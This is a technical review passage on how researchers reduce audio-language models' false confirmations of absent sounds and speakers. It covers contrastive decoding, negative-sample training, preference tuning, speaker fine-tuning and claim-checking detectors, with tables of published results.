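Telling a model to listen has mixed effects. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* tested this with questions about randomly chosen sounds missing from the recording. The instruction "Focus on the given audio and answer the following question" raised SALMONN-7B's F1 for "no" from 0.233 to 0.564, but the single word "Listen" lowered Qwen2-Audio's from 0.302 to 0.202. Allowing a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it should answer. Nesterenko and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio refused most of the answerable questions in one test.

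### Subtracting the answer given without sound

Audio-aware decoding changes how the model chooses its words and requires no training. The model processes each question twice, once with the recording and once with a silent clip of the same length. For every possible next token, the method combines the two raw scores, called logits:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the recording − α × logit with silence

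The setting α controls the strength of the correction. For a yes-or-no question, the score s defined earlier is the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", so the same formula applies to s.

Suppose somebody asks whether a dog is barking in a recording that has no dog. With the recording, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, so s is 0.69 and the model answers "yes". With silence instead, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, so s is 2.08. The recording therefore makes "yes" less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. With α at 1, the adjusted score is 2 × 0.69 − 2.08, or −0.69, and the answer becomes "no".

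The paper says that α = 1 effectively neutralizes the yes-bias because the two sets of logits count equally. The formula does not do this, since the recording counts twice and the silence once. Call the score with silence b, for bias, and the change that the recording makes e, for evidence:

adjusted s = (1 + α)(b + e) − αb = b + (1 + α)e

The bias remains, but the evidence counts for more. In the example, b is 2.08 and e is −1.39, so doubling e is enough to outweigh b.

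Audio-aware decoding therefore has two limits. If the recording makes no difference to the score, e is zero and a biased model still outputs "yes". If the recording pushes the model toward the wrong answer, the method makes the error worse. For example, when Dan's voice raises the score for "Is Bob in this clip?", the method raises it further.

The next table shows how α affects Qwen2-Audio's answers about random sounds. The paper gives the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, and the other figures can be calculated from these because half of the sounds were present.

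| α | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 59.4% | 92.0% | 73.2% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 71.0% | 70.5% | 91.5% | 50.5% | 1.36 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 76.2% | 85.8% | 33.4% | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 49.4% | 76.7% | 76.1% | 22.7% | 1.46 |
| 2.0 | 39.0% | 73.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 1.35 |

At α = 0.5, false alarms fall by almost a third and the model misses almost no additional sounds. d′ also rises, which shows that the method does more than make "no" more likely on every question, possibly because the bias differs between questions and each gets its own correction. At higher values of α, the model misses many more sounds.

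The result is much worse for missing sounds that often accompany the ones in the clip. With α at 1, Qwen2-Audio's F1 for "no" rose from 0.281 to 0.435, but its accuracy stayed below 50%. The accuracy and F1 together imply that the false-alarm rate fell from about 79% to 58% while the hit rate fell from about 73% to 50%, so the model lost slightly more correct answers than it gained.

The paper's main result, an F1 gain of 0.046 to 0.428, includes the effect of an instruction to focus on the audio. This instruction was used with audio-aware decoding at α = 0.5, but not with the models in the comparison. For SALMONN-7B, which had the largest gain, the instruction alone accounts for 0.331 of the 0.428. General ability did not decline at this setting, since accuracy on Clotho-AQA, a broader set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 5.4 to 10.3 percentage points.

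### Which models have a bias to subtract

In *Does Location Matter?*, Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026) tested this kind of decoding on 4,355 questions to which Qwen2-Audio had answered "yes", wrongly in 1,867 cases. Audio-aware decoding corrected 22.4% of the wrong answers but made 3.6% of the right ones wrong. Leaving the audio out, instead of using silence, corrected 40.7% of the wrong answers but made 11.1% of the right ones wrong.

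With no audio, Qwen2-Audio gave "yes" an average probability of about 93%, almost regardless of whether the sound was in the original clip. When the researchers silenced the clips, the model still said "yes" in 89% of the cases where "yes" had been right. Most of its correct "yes" answers therefore did not depend on the sound, which is strong evidence of a yes-bias in this model.

In contrast, silencing the clip changed every one of Audio Flamingo 3's correct "yes" answers to "no". The model almost never answered "yes" without audio, so there was almost nothing to subtract, and neither method improved its accuracy.

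Audio Flamingo 3 answered "yes" to only 11% of the questions, and 93% of those answers were right. Qwen2-Audio's results imply that about half of the sounds were present, so Audio Flamingo 3 missed roughly four fifths of them. It missed far fewer in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Its tendency to say "yes" evidently varies a lot between tests, so a bias toward "no" may partly explain why it accepted so few absent sounds under AHA-Eval's neutral questions.

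### Which errors the subtraction repairs

Methods that subtract a second set of scores in this way are called contrastive decoding. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of wrong answers these methods correct. They tested three models on multiple-choice questions and used GPT-4o to sort the errors into four types. The table shows how many of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors became correct answers, averaged over audio-aware decoding and a version that subtracts the scores for a noisy copy of the recording.

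| Original error | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Claims that there is no audio | 41.2% |
| Guesses openly or refuses to answer | 34.2% |
| Gives a reason for a wrong answer | 22.8% |
| Asserts a wrong answer without a reason | 19.1% |

The models kept 91% to 94% of their correct answers. Almost all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were plain assertions, and only 17.6% of them became correct.

These results suggest that contrastive decoding would correct false confirmations less often than refusals, because false confirmations are usually assertions. It may be more useful against over-refusal. On questions about a speaker's gender, audio-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 67.2% to 88.0%. Of the original errors, 70.7% were claims that there was no audio, although the model could distinguish men's voices from women's.

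Contrastive decoding could be harmful for questions about Bob. When Lin and colleagues removed the audio, the most likely tokens at the start of Qwen2.5-Omni's answer often included "Hmm" and "Sorry". Subtracting their scores makes the model less likely to begin with a hesitation or an apology. But without a reference voice, an answer that begins "Sorry, I can't tell" is the right one. No published experiment has checked whether contrastive decoding suppresses such answers.

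### Subtraction and false premises

Lin and colleagues used questions with a correct option. Soi and colleagues applied audio-aware decoding to the open questions in MISHAP-Bench and left out the audio in the second run. The table shows the share of answers with an unsupported claim, first for questions that presuppose something that is not in the clip, then for questions with any of the three types of false premise about speech clips.

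| Model | Absent Premise, original | Absent Premise, adjusted | Speech clips, original | Speech clips, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.6% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 51.7% | 42.0% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.6% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 20.6% |
| Covo-Audio | 69.6% | 38.7% | 46.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 70.1% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 22.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 73.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 27.1% |
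| Step-Audio 2 mini | 83.7% | 78.8% | 58.0% | 45.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 90.9% | 71.9% | 63.9% | 51.0% |

Every model improved on both measures. Audio Flamingo 3 improved greatly on these presupposing questions but not at all on Khalooei and Sabokrou's neutral ones. This makes sense if the two kinds of question mislead it for different reasons. Its answers to neutral questions depend on the sound, but it can answer a presupposing question using only the question's words. The subtraction makes such answers less likely.

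The improvement does not seem to come simply from the models denying more often, because seven of the eight also made fewer errors when the question wrongly denied something in the clip. To avoid an error on those questions, a model has to contradict the denial or answer that it cannot tell.

Other kinds of subtraction do not work as well. One method subtracts the scores a model produces when instructed to ignore the audio, but only where the model is uncertain. It increased the errors on absent premises in all eight models, possibly because models are not especially uncertain when they accept a false premise.

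Audio-aware decoding can also increase errors. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate on false premises about everyday sounds from 50.6% to 64.4%. MISHAP-Bench has no questions with true premises about the clips, so Soi and colleagues could not measure how many good answers the method made worse. The method also needs two runs of the model and access to its internal scores, so users of a model such as Gemini cannot apply it themselves.

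### Training on sounds that are absent

Models may confirm absent speakers because their training material mostly describes what a recording contains. Kuan and Lee (2025) tested this idea with everyday sounds in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*.

Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, first received the caption of a clip, such as "A woman talks nearby as water pours." When asked to "replay the audio", it listed the woman and the water. When asked for absent sounds, it listed a passing car, birds and a barking dog. This description of absent sounds is called a synthesized negative sample.

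Kuan and Lee then replaced the caption with the recording and trained an adapter so that the same language model would produce the same texts. They left the language model and the audio encoder unchanged. They trained one version only on texts about sounds in the recording, and another on the same number of texts, half of them about absent sounds. They trained a third on texts that each covered both kinds of sound.

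| Training texts | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present sounds only | 74.8% | 66.3% | 91.1% | 58.5% |
| Half present, half absent | 63.4% | 77.5% | 90.9% | 35.9% |
| Both in every text | 61.7% | 74.5% | 86.2% | 37.2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming that half of the sounds were present. This assumption fits the F1 scores in the paper. Replacing half of the texts with negative samples lowered the false alarm rate by more than 20 percentage points, with almost no increase in missed sounds. Accuracy on Clotho-AQA also rose, from 81.5% to 84.3%.

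This is the best evidence that one-sided training contributes to false confirmation. All three versions used the same language model, so the differences between them must come from the audio training. But one-sided training cannot be the only cause, because the model with negative samples still confirmed more than a third of the missing sounds.

The style of the training texts also made a large difference. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the texts, the version trained only on sounds that were present answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions. Adding negative samples lowered this to 80.0%, but accuracy was only 52.6%. A version that learned to reproduce the original captions or labels answered "yes" to 99.1% of the questions.

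Kuan and Lee did not test questions about speakers, but developers of systems that transcribe or extract one person's speech have tried a similar approach. *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a transcriber that receives a reference voice and should output only that speaker's words. To teach it to output nothing when the speaker is absent, the developers paired recordings with the wrong reference voice and raised the share of these pairs during training. The main risk, they note, is that the model may also output nothing when the speaker is present.

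### Preference training against false premises

Seth and colleagues built AHA-Guard, a training set of 120,000 answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. If a question asks about a cow that is not in the recording, the preferred answer corrects the premise. They used the pairs to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

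The set also includes ordinary questions about sounds in the clip. For these, the rejected answer leaves out a real sound or adds a false one, so that the model does not learn to deny everything. The table shows how often the model accepted a sound that was not in the clip, before and after training.

| Recording | Question | Random, before | Random, after | Plausible, before | Plausible, after |
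|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Neutral | 23.58% | 13.88% | 28.32% | 33.16% |
| Unaltered | Presupposing | 68.74% | 39.01% | 79.19% | 40.24% |
| With a voice mentioning the sound | Request for a description | 68.87% | 68.94% | 94.57% | 67.84% |
| With a voice mentioning the sound | Presupposing | 59.59% | 40.62% | 96.71% | 86.63% |

Training roughly halved how often the model accepted false premises on the unaltered recordings. Step-by-step prompting had increased this, so the model needed to learn to check the premise rather than simply reason more.

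For plausible sounds, acceptance fell by 39 points under the presupposing question but rose slightly under the neutral one. If the model had only become more likely to say "no", acceptance would have fallen under both. Accepting a question's premise and tending to answer "yes" therefore seem to be at least partly separate problems, and training against one may not reduce the other.

Training helped much less when a voice in the recording mentioned a plausible sound. If the question presupposed the sound, the model still accepted it 86.63% of the time. The equivalent in a meeting would be Carol saying she heard Bob, and a user then asking what Bob said.

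Seth and colleagues write that the training did not make the model reject real sounds, but this cannot be confirmed with AHA-Eval. The same procedure also produced the training and test questions, using different clips from the same three collections, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with that style of question. Yao and colleagues tried fine-tuning against user pressure, which also reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

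### Teaching a model particular voices

*PALM-Bench* is the only one of these studies that trained an audio language model on questions about absent speakers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio to recognize their 27 target speakers by name, using examples in which the named person was either present or absent.

LoRA was compared with full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, and prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a few vectors to place before each question.

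One group of models was trained only on single-speaker recordings, and another was also trained on recordings with several speakers. The table shows the grader's scores for a LoRA version that added weights to the language model. In the presence task, the model indicates whether named people speak. In the summary task, it reports what a named person said or indicates that the person is absent.

| Voices in the test recording | Presence, trained on one voice | Presence, trained on several | Summary, trained on one voice | Summary, trained on several |
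|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.98% | 87.10% | 87.60% | 84.21% |
| 2 | 59.86% | 86.21% | 34.09% | 78.33% |
| 3 | 54.55% | 87.75% | 14.71% | 62.32% |
| 4 | 72.00% | 87.98% | 14.29% | 71.43% |

With single-voice training, the scores fell sharply when a recording included a second speaker. The model could usually say whether Amy was the speaker in a recording of one person, but it could not pick out her words in a conversation. The higher presence score for four voices is probably noise. The scores in that condition are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 test items.

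Training on several voices largely solved the presence task. Full fine-tuning scored highest, at 99.39% on recordings with one voice. If half of the named people were absent, as in the benchmark's default mix, the false-confirmation rate was at most about 1.2%. With prompts alone, no model had scored above 58.70%.

This result shows that Qwen2-Audio's architecture does not force it to confirm absent speakers, but it may overstate how well the model learned to compare voices. The target speakers came from the part of the source collection that volunteers or actors recorded for the purpose, while the substitutes for absent speakers came from audio gathered on the web. The researchers also added noise, echo and changes of speed only to the recordings of present speakers. A model could learn to rely on these differences instead of the voice. This shortcut would be less useful in a recording that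 mixes several people, which may be one reason why single-voice training transferred so badly.

The trained model can also recognize only the people in its training data. Adding a new colleague would mean training it again, and a LoRA run took about nine hours. The voice-comparison training of Li et al. avoids this limitation because it works with any pair of clips, but it made the model accept more wrong voices in Chinese recordings.

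Some versions lost general abilities as well. The researchers measured errors in transcribing Chinese and English, and accuracy on the general listening test MMAU.

| Version of Qwen2-Audio | Chinese character errors | English word errors | MMAU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 15% | 64% |
| Full fine-tuning | 62% | 25% | 51% |
| LoRA in the language model | 13% | 16% | 62% |
| LoRA in the audio encoder | 440% | 116% | 30% |
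| Prompt tuning | 3% | 15% | 63% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because it counts words that the model adds. Full fine-tuning gave the best scores on absent speakers but seriously harmed the model's performance elsewhere. The harm was worst when the researchers trained only the audio encoder, even though that would be the part to improve if the model could not tell voices apart.

Prompt tuning preserved nearly everything. After training on several voices, the tuned model scored above 99% on identifying whether a speaker was present in recordings with two to four people, but only 70.29% in recordings with one. Its summaries were poor, scoring about 29% to 35% for recordings with several people. Evidently, a model that correctly identifies a speaker as present can still misreport what that speaker said.

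### Checking each claim against the sound

Another approach checks the model's answer afterwards, without changing the model. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues published a detector for invented sounds in descriptions. It builds on their finding that a model attends to the audio about as much when it describes invented sounds as when it describes real ones, so the total amount of attention cannot distinguish the two.

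The detector works in four steps:

1. The model describes the clip, and its own language model lists the sounds in the description.
2. For each sound, the detector finds the moments of the recording that received the most attention while the model wrote the relevant words.
3. It compares the hidden states for those moments with a stored collection of hidden states from written captions, and retrieves the closest captions.
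4. It counts how many of these moments have a retrieved caption that mentions the same kind of sound, and flags the claim if there are too few.

In one example, Audio Flamingo 3 correctly reported flowing water but also reported a bleating goat that was not in the recording. The captions retrieved for the water described water, but those retrieved for the goat did not describe a goat.

On clips from AudioSet Strong, a collection with detailed sound labels, the detector flagged 65.7% of the sounds that Audio Flamingo 3 invented, and 86.5% of its flags were correct. Its flags were less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni (59.8% correct) and Step-Audio 2 mini (43.3% correct).

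To correct a description, Sun and colleagues silenced the moments behind the flagged sounds and asked the model to describe the clip again. In the goat example, this removed the goat but also the water, because the two claims relied on overlapping parts of the recording. They therefore protected the moments that supported other sounds. With this change, the rate of invented sounds on AudioSet Strong fell from 22.7% to 14.9% for Audio Flamingo 3, and the descriptions covered slightly more of the real sounds. For Step-Audio 2 mini, the rate barely changed, from 19.7% to 19.4%, and coverage fell from 30.5% to 27.8%.

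The detector would not catch a false claim about Bob. It scores only sounds it can match to a fixed list of categories, and the captions contain no information about how Bob sounds. The detector might be able to check a claim that a woman spoke, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

Checking for a named person would need a reference recording of their voice. *Context-Aware Query Refinement for Target Sound Extraction* (2025) describes how developers have handled absent speakers in systems that use such a reference to extract one speaker from a mixture. Training the extractor on recordings without the target speaker reduced wrong extractions but made it worse at extracting the right person. Other developers left the extractor unchanged and added a separate speaker-verification module that replaces the output with silence when the person is absent.

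An application built on an audio language model could use the same arrangement. A verification network would compare Bob's reference voice with the recording, and a question such as "Does Bob sound angry?" would reach the model only if the network found a match. Verification networks make more errors on very short clips, so the application could still miss a brief interruption by Bob.
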